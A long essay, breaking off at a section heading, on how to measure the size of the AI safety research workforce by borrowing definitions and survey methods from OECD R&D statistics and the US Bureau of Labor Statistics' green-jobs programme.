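# Measuring the AI safety workforce with the methods of R&D and green-jobs statistics

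## What is being counted, and the terms needed to count it

The AI safety workforce is the people who do research aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether unintended or malicious. No statistical agency publishes its size, and unofficial estimates differ. One tally of staff at organisations known for AI safety work came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 by two major machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, as safety papers.

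All of these figures could be right, because they measure different things. The 1,100 is a sum of working time, nearly half of it from people in policy, governance and advocacy. Olson's 373 counts employees at only four companies. The conference figure is a share of papers, and a paper may have one author or thirty. Comparing 3.4% of staff with 8.3% of papers therefore doesn't show which figure is too low.

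Statistical agencies faced this problem with research and development (R&D) from the 1960s and with green jobs around 2010. Both kinds of work are found in many industries and occupations, and the agencies had to settle definitions, units and survey methods before they could count either.

### The research and where people do it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliable output to loss of human control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

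*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), divides research on these problems into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control. Risk assessment includes testing what a model can do and estimating how likely it is to escape human control. Developing trustworthy systems covers specifying what a system is for, designing and building it, and verifying that it works as specified. This includes much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Control covers monitoring systems already in operation and stopping them when necessary.

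Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, and the field's boundary changes over time. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. A headcount that followed the report's scope would have lost every researcher on algorithmic bias in a single year, even if none had changed jobs. Statisticians call this a break in series, meaning a change of definition, list or method that makes earlier and later figures incomparable.

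Four kinds of organisation do AI safety work. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do, work almost entirely on safety. Governments have set up institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute. Universities also do a great deal of the work. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of AI safety articles, with Tsinghua University fifth.

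None of those four exists mainly to do safety research. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon may spend the spring making a model better at coding and the autumn making it harder to trick, with the same students and on the same grant. That person could count as one safety researcher, half of one or none, depending on the unit of measurement.

### Units, lists and dates

Headcount is the number of individuals who do any of the work, however little. If three researchers at a company work only on safety and four others spend part of their time on it, the headcount is seven.

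A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a quantity of work: the hours that people spend on it in a year, divided by the hours of one full-time job. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current international standard for R&D statistics, gives a formula for the total:

FTE = full-time R&D staff + (hours other staff spend on R&D ÷ hours in a full-time year)

Suppose the four part-timers in the example each spend 500 hours a year on safety, and a full-time year is 1,800 hours. The company then has 3 + 2,000/1,800, or about 4.1, safety FTEs, and its headcount of seven is equally correct.

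The two units can differ by much more than that. In one of the OECD's worked examples, an employee on a 40% contract spends 60% of that time on R&D for half a year. That employee counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE, but as one person in a headcount. The choice of unit therefore matters little for a nonprofit whose researchers all work full time on safety, but a lot for a university department or a large AI company, where many people may each spend a little of their time on it.

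A survey also needs a list to draw from, called a frame, which is meant to cover the whole target population. For R&D surveys, the OECD defines that population as the institutions that perform or fund R&D. A directory of AI safety nonprofits could serve as a frame, but it would omit a professor in Beijing with ten students working on alignment. This error is called undercoverage. In AI safety, the frame may differ greatly from the target population, since nobody keeps a register of the field.

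The performer is the organisation that carries out the research. When a foundation gives a university a grant to study how a model computes its answers, the university is the performer and the foundation is the funder. The OECD recommends collecting data from performers and using funders' figures as a complement, and warns that the two approaches yield different results. Performers know who did the work and for how long. Funders know how much they paid, but the money may have been spent on something else or may not have been spent yet.

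Last, a stock is a quantity on a given date, and a flow is what enters or leaves over a period. The people employed in safety research on 31 December are a stock, and those hired during the year are a flow. The two are easy to mix up in a young field. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the field's 1,100 FTEs the year before. The field will not necessarily triple, because some fellows return to a degree, some take jobs elsewhere, and some may go through two programmes and be counted twice. A three-month fellowship is also a quarter of an FTE at most. To calculate the growth of the stock from the number of graduates, one must know how many of them stayed and how many existing researchers left.

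### Two official traditions

In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, met national experts on R&D statistics in Frascati, Italy. Their *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development* became known as the *Frascati Manual*, after the town. It was soon the global standard for comparing how much money and how many people countries devote to R&D. The 2015 edition is the seventh.

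The Frascati Manual was originally meant to let governments follow their own research effort over time and compare it with that of other countries. Once governments had comparable figures, they used them to set targets. Many countries now refer to the manual in legislation, and some use its definition, sometimes reworded, in their tax relief rules. The System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, has counted R&D spending as investment since its 2008 revision, using the Frascati definition. The OECD therefore changes its core definition as little as it can. It also reports that requests to clarify the definition often reflect "conflicting agendas and vested interests". Anyone who proposes an official definition of AI safety research should expect similar requests.

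R&D poses nearly the same counting problem as AI safety. It happens throughout the economy, but a few organisations do most of it, and the organisations doing it change over time. Industry codes are a poor guide to who does R&D because the code for scientific research and development covers only organisations whose main business is research. A car maker's engine laboratory, for example, falls under car manufacturing. The OECD's solution is to ask performers what they do and then sort the answers into four sectors: business enterprise, government, higher education and private non-profit.

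The OECD's sectors for R&D statistics match the companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits that do AI safety research almost one for one, so a safety survey could use them unchanged. However, under the OECD rules, a nonprofit that sells its services on the market belongs to the business enterprise sector, which could apply to an evaluation group that charges AI companies for its tests.

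Green-jobs statistics are newer than R&D statistics, and the American series did not last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Green Jobs Overview* (2013) traces the programme to a budget request for fiscal year 2010. The bureau proposed to measure employment and wages at businesses whose primary activities were green, and to describe occupations involved "in whole or in part" in green economic activities. It published a draft definition in March 2010, took comments, consulted other agencies and issued the final version that September.

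No industry code meant "green", so staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed every detailed definition in the North American industry classification to find industries where green goods and services might be produced. Even a perfect list of those industries would have missed some of the work, such as cutting waste at a factory that makes ordinary furniture. The bureau's draft notice, *Comment Request* (2010), therefore set out two approaches. The output approach counts jobs that produce green goods or services. The process approach is based on whether a business's production methods benefit the environment, whatever it produces, and is relevant to any industry. The bureau expected the two approaches to count different jobs, with some overlap.

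The same distinction applies to AI safety. An organisation-based count, the counterpart of the output approach, covers jobs in organisations that the statistician has classed as part of the field. An activity-based count starts from hours or tasks and covers safety work wherever people do it. A researcher at METR would appear in both. An engineer at a bank who spends two days a week developing new ways to stop its chatbot from leaking customers' data would appear only in the activity-based count, and only if the definition of safety research included such work.

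Occupation codes are no more help than industry codes. Official employment statistics probably classify a safety researcher at OpenAI as a computer scientist or a software developer, just as they would a colleague who works on making the model faster. A statistician therefore cannot count the AI safety workforce by querying an existing labour-force survey, however large.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics ended its green-jobs programme early, under the federal spending cuts of 2013, eliminating all of its "measuring green jobs" products, including the data on employment, occupations and wages. R&D statistics have lasted for more than sixty years, probably in part because tax rules and GDP calculations now depend on them. An annual count of AI safety work would start without that protection.

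### Pledges and proposals that need a measured share

The size of the AI safety field matters to anyone deciding whether to fund it, join it or regulate AI companies. It matters even more because several commitments and proposals concern a safety share, the fraction of a person's time, a team's budget or a company's computing power ("compute") that goes to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reviews the main ones. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors argued that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, as part of a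 plan to pace frontier AI development.

These percentages cannot be compared directly. Bengio's third is a share of money, and "ethical use" includes work that OpenAI's alignment pledge would exclude. The AI Futures Project would set a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research only. OpenAI's 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by 2023, which is a fixed quantity. If a company's compute doubled every six months, as in the scenario Gan models, it could keep such a promise while safety's share of its compute fell from 20% to 5% in a year.

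The numerator is harder still. The reference case in Gan's model is a laboratory that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Suppose its managers decide that a fifth of the capability research, the part that trains models to follow instructions more faithfully, counts as alignment. The safety share triples, from 5% to 15%, although the laboratory uses its compute exactly as before. The managers could do this in good faith, because making a model do what its users intend fits the usual definition of alignment research and also makes a better product.

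Published counts of AI safety research differ widely. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds 2,328 safety papers worldwide between 2019 and 2026. Part of the gap exists because the second count covers only three conferences, but ETO also defines the field much more broadly.

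An auditor with a complete log of every chip-hour at OpenAI would still need a rule for deciding which hours were safety research. Compute can be detected and measured, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan notes, and legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

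## Deciding what counts as AI safety research and development

To count AI safety research, a statistician needs a rule for what qualifies as research and another for what qualifies as safety. The statistician can take the first almost unchanged from R&D statistics, which also offer a method for defining safety but not a definition.

### The five tests for R&D

The OECD defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The definition includes knowledge of humankind, culture and society, so a study of how AI companies react to liability law can qualify, just as a study of neural networks can. The work must meet all five of the OECD's criteria, at least in principle, by being novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

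Novel work aims at new findings. In a company, the findings must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry, which rules out copying and reverse engineering. A company that rebuilds a rival's published filter against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) is not doing R&D. An attempt to reproduce a published result can count if it finds discrepancies. The test is hard to apply to AI companies because they keep many methods secret. One may spend a year developing a method without knowing that a competitor already uses it.

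In 2015 the OECD described creative work as aimed at new concepts or ideas, not routine changes, and as needing a contribution from a researcher, because human input is inherent to creativity. How to treat an experiment that an AI agent designs and runs is an open question, but the time a researcher spends supervising it would still count.

Work is uncertain if nobody can say precisely at the start what the results will be, what it will cost or how long it will take. Engineers are doing R&D when they build a prototype to see whether a risky idea works, but not when they build a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate.

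Systematic work has a plan, a budget, and records of both process and outcome. One or more employees looking for a solution to a practical problem can qualify if at least one of them is a researcher.

Finally, other researchers must be able to use the results and reproduce them. Failed experiments count, and so does secret work if the company records it for its own researchers. Unpublished safety research inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind can therefore meet this requirement, although it would not appear in a count of papers.

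R&D comes in three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena without a particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more, to create or improve products or processes.

A team that studies how language models represent true and false statements is doing basic research. If it then investigates whether those representations can be used to detect when a model is deceiving its user, it is doing applied research. Building a working lie detector and testing it until it is reliable is experimental development. Running the finished detector on customers' conversations is not R&D. If a fault turns up that takes new research to fix, the OECD counts that research as R&D and calls it "feedback" R&D.

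All three types of R&D count, so a dispute over whether a project is basic or applied doesn't affect the total. The type is still worth asking about because the OECD expects experimental development to be the largest part of business R&D, and a safety survey could show whether AI companies follow that pattern.

### Software, testing and mixed purposes

Much AI safety work consists of writing software, most of which is not R&D. The OECD counts a software project as R&D only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and the project aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. Original security techniques and more efficient algorithms based on new techniques count, but standard encryption, routine debugging of existing systems and new features for an existing program do not. The advance may be small, since the OECD accepts that progress in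 software is generally incremental.

Routine tests are also excluded, "even if undertaken by R&D personnel", so a job title doesn't determine whether work counts as R&D. A hospital's ordinary blood tests are medical care, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is R&D. Likewise, staff at a consumer laboratory are not doing R&D when they check products against a standard, but they are when they devise a substantially better test.

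Many organisations do research alongside other work. Where an institution exists mainly for R&D, the OECD counts its secondary activities as R&D only if they primarily serve the research. Where research is itself a secondary activity, the statistician should separate it from the other work and count it.

A similar rule covers expensive objects with two uses. If the first of a new line of nuclear power stations both generates electricity and serves as an experiment, only the extra cost of the experiment is R&D. A company might train a model for sale while also testing whether leaving certain biology papers out of its training data makes it less useful for weapons. By analogy, only the extra cost of that test is safety R&D.

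### Field and objective

Official statistics classify R&D separately by field of research, which describes its content, and by objective, which describes its purpose. The OECD sorts projects into six broad fields and 42 narrower ones according to the knowledge they draw on, the phenomena they study, their methods and their areas of application. For government R&D budgets, it lists 14 objectives, including health, energy and defence. The OECD gives the example of a project to develop fuel cells that will power military equipment in remote places. The content is engineering related to energy, but the defence ministry pays for the project and its primary objective is defence.

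AI safety is much more like an objective than a field of research. Classifying research by field identifies safety work no better than occupation codes do, since most technical safety research would fall under computer and information sciences, and studies of AI regulation under law or political science. A count of AI safety R&D therefore needs to test both whether the work is R&D and whether safety is its main objective.

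The second test is harder to apply than the first. For government budgets, the OECD recommends asking funders about objectives, because performers are the least likely to supply that information. Funders and performers may also disagree about a project's objective. A foundation may give a grant to prevent AI catastrophes, and the professor who receives it may regard the project as ordinary work on image recognition.

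The OECD does not generally recommend splitting business R&D by social objective, since companies are unlikely to think of their spending in those terms. It says the question can be worth asking where a government has policies to steer business R&D towards a particular goal. AI safety could become such a case, and a single question about safety would be easier to answer than a list of 14 objectives. Still, few statistical offices have tried to ask any company for the main objective of each research project, so a survey that asked OpenAI for this would have little precedent.

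### Ten activities under both tests

The table applies both tests to ten common activities. "Support" means work that helps the field but is not R&D.

| Activity | Is it R&D? | Is safety the main objective? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: studying how a model computes its answers | Yes | Depends on the project | Disputed |
| Training models to follow instructions | Yes, if the method is new | Safety and usefulness are hard to separate | Disputed |
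| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its faults | Only if it looks for new kinds of fault | Usually | Disputed |
| Routine evaluation before a release | Normally no | Usually | Disputed; support by default |
| Developing a new evaluation method | Yes | Yes, if it measures danger or safeguards | Research |
| Content moderation | No, except new methods | Often protects users from other people, not from AI | Mostly outside the field |
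| Policy research | Yes, if it produces new knowledge | Depends on the question | Disputed |
| Advocacy | No | Yes | Support |
| Running a fellowship | No, but the fellows' research may be | Yes | Support |
| Security engineering | Only if it develops new techniques | Also protects trade secrets | Disputed |

Interpretability research easily passes the first test. On the second, its supporters argue that nobody can verify that a model is safe without understanding how it works. A sceptic can reply that much of the research has no application in view, and that someone who studies how a tiny network adds two numbers may just be curious. The OECD's category of "oriented" basic research helps here, because it covers work that has no specific use in view but is expected to help solve recognised problems. It could include projects whose plan or grant names a safety problem, and would exclude those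 done purely out of curiosity.

Teaching a model to follow instructions counts as alignment under the usual definition, but it also improves the product. By one rough estimate, more than 500 FTEs in the industry work on this and related ways of adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training. If none of them are already counted among the 1,100 FTEs at organisations known for AI safety, including them would raise that total by almost half.

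Red-teaming can be inventive, and its outcome is uncertain, which favours counting it as R&D. But a contractor who tries the same list of known jailbreaks on every new model is doing routine testing. Even an ingenious attack fails the Frascati Manual's requirement that R&D be transferable or reproducible if the company just blocks it and nobody records how it worked.

The case for counting routine pre-release evaluations as R&D rests on an analogy with clinical trials. By convention, official statistics can treat the first three phases of clinical trials as R&D, and these also test a product before it reaches the market. However, a trial investigates an unknown effect of a new drug, whereas a routine evaluation repeats a fixed procedure. Counting such evaluations would require a similar explicit convention. They may also be R&D when the developer uses the results to improve the model before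 release, but then they belong to a larger project whose main objective is probably a better product.

How policy work is classified may have a large effect on the total, because policy, governance and advocacy account for nearly half of the 1,100 FTEs. The OECD's definition of R&D includes research that gives decision-makers thorough knowledge of social, economic or natural phenomena. It excludes close support for policy, such as advice, media relations and legal work, and the OECD warns that some consultancy is "inaccurately presented as R&D". An economist is doing research when estimating how liability rules change AI companies' spending on testing, but not when briefing a senator on a bill. Think-tank staff could object that briefings make research useful, but a drug company's sales force also does this, and its work is not R&D.

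Security engineers at AI companies protect models from theft, and a stolen model could do great harm without its safeguards. But the companies would protect such expensive property even if its theft endangered no one. Developing new security techniques is R&D whatever its purpose, so the only dispute is over the second test, whether the work counts as AI safety. Installing standard encryption fails the first test because it isn't R&D, so the second doesn't need to be applied.

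The remaining rows are easier to classify. A moderator who removes abusive posts is not doing AI safety R&D, because the job is to apply existing rules, usually to what other people wrote. Developing a new filter for a model's own output would be safety research. Lobbyists and fellowship programme staff do no R&D, and neither do grantmakers, since the OECD excludes raising, managing and distributing research money. But the OECD counts doctoral students and their supervisors as R&D personnel, and a fellow who does original research under a mentor is in much the same position.

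### Where researchers put the boundary

Researchers who have measured the AI safety field have defined it very differently. Some technical researchers use a definition that covers only technical work aimed at preventing future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. This includes alignment, instruction-following and methods of controlling untrustworthy models, but not work on policy or misuse. The definition would exclude a team that prevents terrorists from using a chatbot to design a virus, because the terrorists intend the harm, but it could include a team that makes a chatbot better at following recipes, since that is a form of instruction-following.

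In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified papers from ten conferences using a definition of AI safety that includes misuse as well as misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva classed papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless they treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, and put papers on the robustness of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate reliability class. Silva chose this boundary to criticise it. Similar boundaries in AI companies' published safety frameworks determine which risks oblige a company to act, and most of those frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, although Silva notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

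Silva argues that this boundary between safety and ethics depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. The best evidence comes from several papers which found that safety measures, including toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers still described the harm as an ethics problem. Silva concedes that the classification rules partly guarantee that research on race will be classed as ethics, and so also checked the wording of the abstracts, among other measures that don't depend on the classes. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. This shows that researchers use separate vocabularies, but not why they do. Some may prefer "ethics" because they distrust the safety field.

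The opposing view, that extinction is in a category of its own, justifies a separate count of the people working to prevent it, but doesn't justify reserving the word "safety" for their work. Silva cites a 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that all other issues would stop mattering once everyone was dead. Someone who accepts that will want to know how many people work on preventing extinction, and can't learn this from a total that includes facial-recognition audits.

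In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a much broader field. They worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other approaches, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training data are mislabelled. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers about superintelligence.

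That result is partly due to the method. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is the ordinary technical word for a classifier that tolerates noise. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on advanced AI appears, and their search ended in November 2023. The review shows that many engineers have long worked on the safety of AI without any interest in superintelligence, but it cannot show what share of today's field they make up.

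*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two complaints that keep the safety and ethics communities apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to implement. Both complaints are about what the world should work on, which a statistician can't settle by choosing a definition.

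The choice still has a large effect on the numbers. Silva compared the two classifications on papers that both covered. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva's scheme put only 27% in the safety class and another 31% under reliability. Counting reliability as safety would raise the overlap to 58%.

Authors are harder to sort into safety and ethics than papers are. In Roytburg and Miller's data, only 9.5% of papers matched both safety and ethics keywords, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. A survey that asked these authors to choose one community would miss their work in the other. It should instead classify projects and let each person list several.

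### One dataset, several totals

Since the disagreement won't go away, a survey should collect data that each side can add up in its own way. The International Energy Agency does this in its energy statistics. It collects figures on research, development and demonstration, a broader concept than the OECD's R&D, because building a first full-scale plant is often an important and risky part of developing an energy technology. It lists demonstration separately, so anyone who wants the narrower figure can leave it out.

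The definition of AI safety could have three nested tiers. The core would be R&D whose main objective is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through malfunction or misuse. The broad tier would add R&D on discrimination, privacy and the reliability of narrower systems, as well as research that gives equal weight to safety and another aim. The widest tier would add support work.

Here is how that might look for an imaginary country:

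| Group | FTEs | Enters the total at |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control research on advanced AI | 120 | Core |
| Research on preventing misuse | 60 | Core |
| Research on bias and discrimination | 90 | Broad |
| Research on the reliability of narrow systems | 150 | Broad |
| Research with safety and capability as equal aims | 80 | Broad |
| Routine evaluation, advocacy, grantmaking and fellowship staff | 100 | Support |

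The core is 180 FTEs, the broad field is 500, and the field with support work is 600. A researcher who excludes misuse can report 120. Someone who accepts Silva's argument can add bias research to the core and report 270, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's conception of the field would probably come closest to 500. All of these figures can be calculated from the same survey, so the fivefold difference between the largest and smallest comes entirely from how the field is defined.

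For this to work, the questionnaire must ask about the components, not the tiers. It should ask whether the work is R&D, how central safety is to it, what kind of harm it addresses and what kind of system it concerns. If it asked "Do you work on core AI safety?", respondents would apply their own definitions and nobody could separate the answers afterwards. Silva takes a similar approach to classifying papers, keeping reliability as a separate class so that readers who prefer a broader definition can add it to safety.

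The OECD excludes indirect support, such as cleaning, building security and central personnel departments, from its figures for R&D staff, but includes an allowance for it in R&D spending. If a safety survey counted a fellowship's organisers as staff and a university's payroll office only as a cost, the two kinds of support would not be comparable. The simplest rule is to count people whose own work is specifically about AI safety as staff, and general administration only in spending.

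A fair objection is that the label "core" makes research on a hypothetical loss of control seem more central than research on racial discrimination, which already happens. Silva attacks a ranking close to this one. Descriptive names, such as "research on advanced-AI risks", would avoid most of the problem, and publishing every component next to the totals would solve the rest.

### Work that advances both safety and capability

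Some work, such as training models to follow instructions, serves both safety and capability, and no questionnaire can separate the two. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a paper on this kind of training among the influential contributions to keeping AI under control.

Statisticians have three ways to handle such work. They can assign all of it to its primary objective, as the OECD does in international comparisons of government budgets. This is simple, but it counts all of a project that is 51% safety and none of one that is 49% safety. They can count the work under both headings, as some countries do for research that is both biotechnology and nanotechnology, but the headings then add up to more than the total. Or they can report it on a separate line, as in the example. A separate line is the best choice for AI safety, because the proportions are a matter of opinion and an even split would give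 a false impression of precision.

In Silva's study, a paper's topic was easier to judge than the importance of its purpose. One language model decided whether each paper belonged to safety or ethics, and a second rated that concern as a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal. When Silva repeated both steps with a different model, agreement on the first was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether the concern was more than a side note was only 0.46. The scale exaggerates the difference, because most papers were rated above a side note and chance agreement was therefore high. On a measure less sensitive to this, the second figure was 0.79. Researchers know their own purposes better than a model reading an abstract does, but they may have reasons to misreport them.

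A separate line also helps expose relabelling by companies that have promised a certain safety share. In the example, suppose managers reclassify all 80 dual-purpose FTEs as alignment research. The core grows by 44%, from 180 to 260, although nobody's work has changed. The combined total of the core and dual-purpose lines stays at 260, so anyone who looks at both lines will see what happened. This check only detects relabelling between the two lines. If the company also reclassifies ordinary product research as dual-purpose, the combined total rises too.

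The Frascati tests offer some protection against that. The OECD recommends checking that work is systematic by identifying the project's purpose and source of funding. A survey can therefore ask what purpose the company recorded when the project began, before there was a safety figure to improve. Statistical offices also question implausible answers. The OECD expects only a small share of business R&D to be basic research and advises the offices to check with companies that report a lot of it. The offices could also check with a company whose reported safety research doubled in a year while its list of projects stayed the same.

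Universities and nonprofits also have incentives to use or avoid the "safety" label. A machine-learning group may call its work safety research when a safety foundation is offering grants. A medical AI researcher may avoid the word because people associate it with extinction. Asking people whether they "work in AI safety" would therefore overcount some groups and undercount others.

Two questions would better identify each project's purpose. Would the organisation still have paid for the project if it made no AI system safer? Would the organisation still have paid for it if it made no AI system more useful? Safety is the main objective if the answers are no and yes, and capability is if they are yes and no. Any other combination goes on the dual-purpose line. People can slant their answers to hypothetical questions, so the survey should compare them with the project's records.

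## Counting by organisation

The most direct way to measure a field is to list its organisations, find out how many people each employs, and add up the numbers. The hard parts are finding the organisations and deciding how to treat those that also do other work. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted green jobs, it had a register of employers and the budget to send 120,000 questionnaires, whereas the figure of 1,100 AI safety FTEs comes from one person searching the web.

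### How BLS counted green jobs

The final BLS definition kept both the output and the process approach. Output jobs are in businesses whose goods or services benefit the environment or conserve natural resources. In process jobs, the worker's own duties make production cleaner or less wasteful. BLS planned a separate survey for each, so an engineer who cuts waste at a solar panel factory might be counted twice.

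Sommers (2013), a BLS assistant commissioner, writes in *BLS green jobs overview* that the definition of a green job had to be objective, measurable and compatible with standard classifications. Sommers explains that objectivity ruled out testing whether a green job was a good job. Several commenters on the draft wanted BLS to consider wages or union membership, but BLS refused because it would have had to decide, for instance, how safe a workplace must be for its jobs to count. It also gave up on listing green occupations, since an electrician does much the same work at a wind farm as at a coal plant.

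To measure output jobs, BLS ran the Green Goods and Services survey. Its staff reviewed roughly 1,200 detailed industries and kept the 333 that might produce something green. These contained 2.1 million establishments, or workplaces, and a fifth of American employment in 2011. A revision of the classification later changed the number of industries to 325, the figure in BLS's *Green Goods and Services (GGS)*.

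BLS counted a product as green only at the stage where the environmental benefit occurs. It counted growing organic food but not transporting or selling it, and making steel from scrap but not making filing cabinets from that steel. A similar rule would suit AI safety. It would count the team that develops a new safeguard for language models but not the thousands of companies that install it.

Next, BLS drew a sample of about 120,000 establishments, mainly from the records that employers file for unemployment insurance. It expected green producers to be rare, so it also used web searches and a commercial database to list about 13,000 establishments known to produce something green, and gave these a higher chance of selection. The precaution made sense, because 81.6% of the establishments in the candidate industries had no green output. In a random sample of software companies, an even smaller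 share would probably do AI safety research.

BLS asked each establishment what share of its revenue came from green goods and services. It had tried asking for the number of employees who worked on them, but most businesses that sold both green and other products couldn't say, partly because the same people worked on both. BLS therefore borrowed a method from Statistics Canada and estimated the number from revenue:

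green jobs = total employees × green share of revenue

Suppose a window factory has 80 employees and earns a quarter of its revenue from energy-efficient windows. BLS would count 20 of its jobs as green, then scale up that count to represent similar factories outside the sample. On average, each sampled establishment represented about 18 in the candidate industries, though the weights varied by state and industry.

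The survey counted 3.1 million green jobs in 2010, or 2.4% of wage and salary employment. About 2.3 million were in the private sector and 860,000 in the public sector. Around 70% of sampled establishments responded.

The formula assumes that a dollar of green sales takes as much labour as a dollar of other sales. If green output takes *k* times as much labour per dollar, and *r* is its share of revenue, its true share of the jobs is

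*kr* ÷ (*kr* + 1 − *r*)

If efficient windows take twice as much labour per dollar, 40% of the factory's jobs are green, or 32 instead of 20. The assumption makes no difference where an establishment's revenue is all green or not green at all. In BLS's data, establishments with only green output had 59% of all green jobs, so the assumption affects the other 41%.

A revenue share would be nearly useless for measuring the AI safety workforce. OpenAI earns its money from customers who use its models, and its alignment researchers sell nothing, so safety's share of its revenue would be close to zero. A start-up that sells only safety tests would have a share of 100%, so even its sales staff would all count as safety workers.

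BLS asked nonprofits, government bodies and new businesses without revenue a different question, which would suit most AI safety organisations better. It asked what percentage of their employees worked primarily on green output. The word "primarily" has a large effect where many people spend a small part of their time on the work. Take a university department with 40 researchers, of whom four work only on AI safety and 30 spend 30% of their time on it. BLS's question would give four jobs, but the department does 13 FTEs of safety work.

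### Bus drivers and refuse collectors

A month after BLS published its total, Kreutzer (2012) attacked it in *BLS Green Jobs Report*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Kreutzer pointed out that the 3.1 million jobs included 160,896 in school and employee bus transport, 116,293 in waste collection and 106,865 in shops selling used goods. Engineering services accounted for only 100,847. Kreutzer called the total useless for measuring what green-jobs policies achieved.

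The numbers are right, and BLS's own occupational data are consistent with them. Sommers reports that in November 2011, establishments with only green revenue had about 540,000 transport and material-moving jobs, more than their production and office jobs combined.

But these jobs are a small share of the total. Bus transport and waste collection together account for 9% of the 3.1 million green jobs BLS counted, and adding used-goods shops brings the share to 12%. Without all three, the count would still have been about 2.7 million.

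Whether refuse collection and bus jobs count as green depends on the definition. BLS explicitly included collecting, reusing and recycling waste, so it counted refuse collectors deliberately. It presumably included buses because a full bus pollutes less than the cars it replaces. BLS had not set out to count new jobs, so its count will seem absurd to someone who thinks of a green job as a new job in clean technology.

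Kreutzer's argument about policy is stronger, because a count of everyone in a field in a single year can't show how many jobs a policy added, however good the definition is. More than half of the jobs in steel mills counted as green because the mills use so much scrap, but their use of scrap had been growing for decades before any green-jobs programme. Of the 44,152 green jobs in electricity generation, 35,755 were at nuclear plants that were already running, and no subsidy for green jobs had created them.

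Kreutzer's most quotable comparison is weaker. Kreutzer found over 30 times as many green jobs in servicing septic tanks and portable toilets as in solar power generation, which had only 400. But solar panels need few people to run them once installed, and Kreutzer acknowledges that BLS counted the people who make and install them under other industries. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *BLS Counts Green Goods and Services Jobs*, construction had 372,100 green jobs, including those building renewable power plants.

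BLS counted secretaries as green workers for a different reason than bus drivers. It included every job at an establishment whose revenue was all green, so a solar installation company's managers and office staff counted too. BLS could have excluded the bus drivers by narrowing its definition of green, but to exclude the secretaries it would have had to count something other than whole establishments. A count of AI safety jobs can similarly include content moderators because its definition is too broad, or METR's accountant because it counts whole organisations.

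BLS ran into this problem when it looked at occupations. It considered applying the revenue share to every occupation at an establishment, but that would have counted some solar panel installers as not green if their employer also did ordinary roofing. So it published separate figures for establishments with all, some or no green revenue. Applying a 3% safety share to every occupation at an AI company would likewise count 3% of its cooks, and only 3% of its alignment researchers, as AI safety workers.

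### The British series

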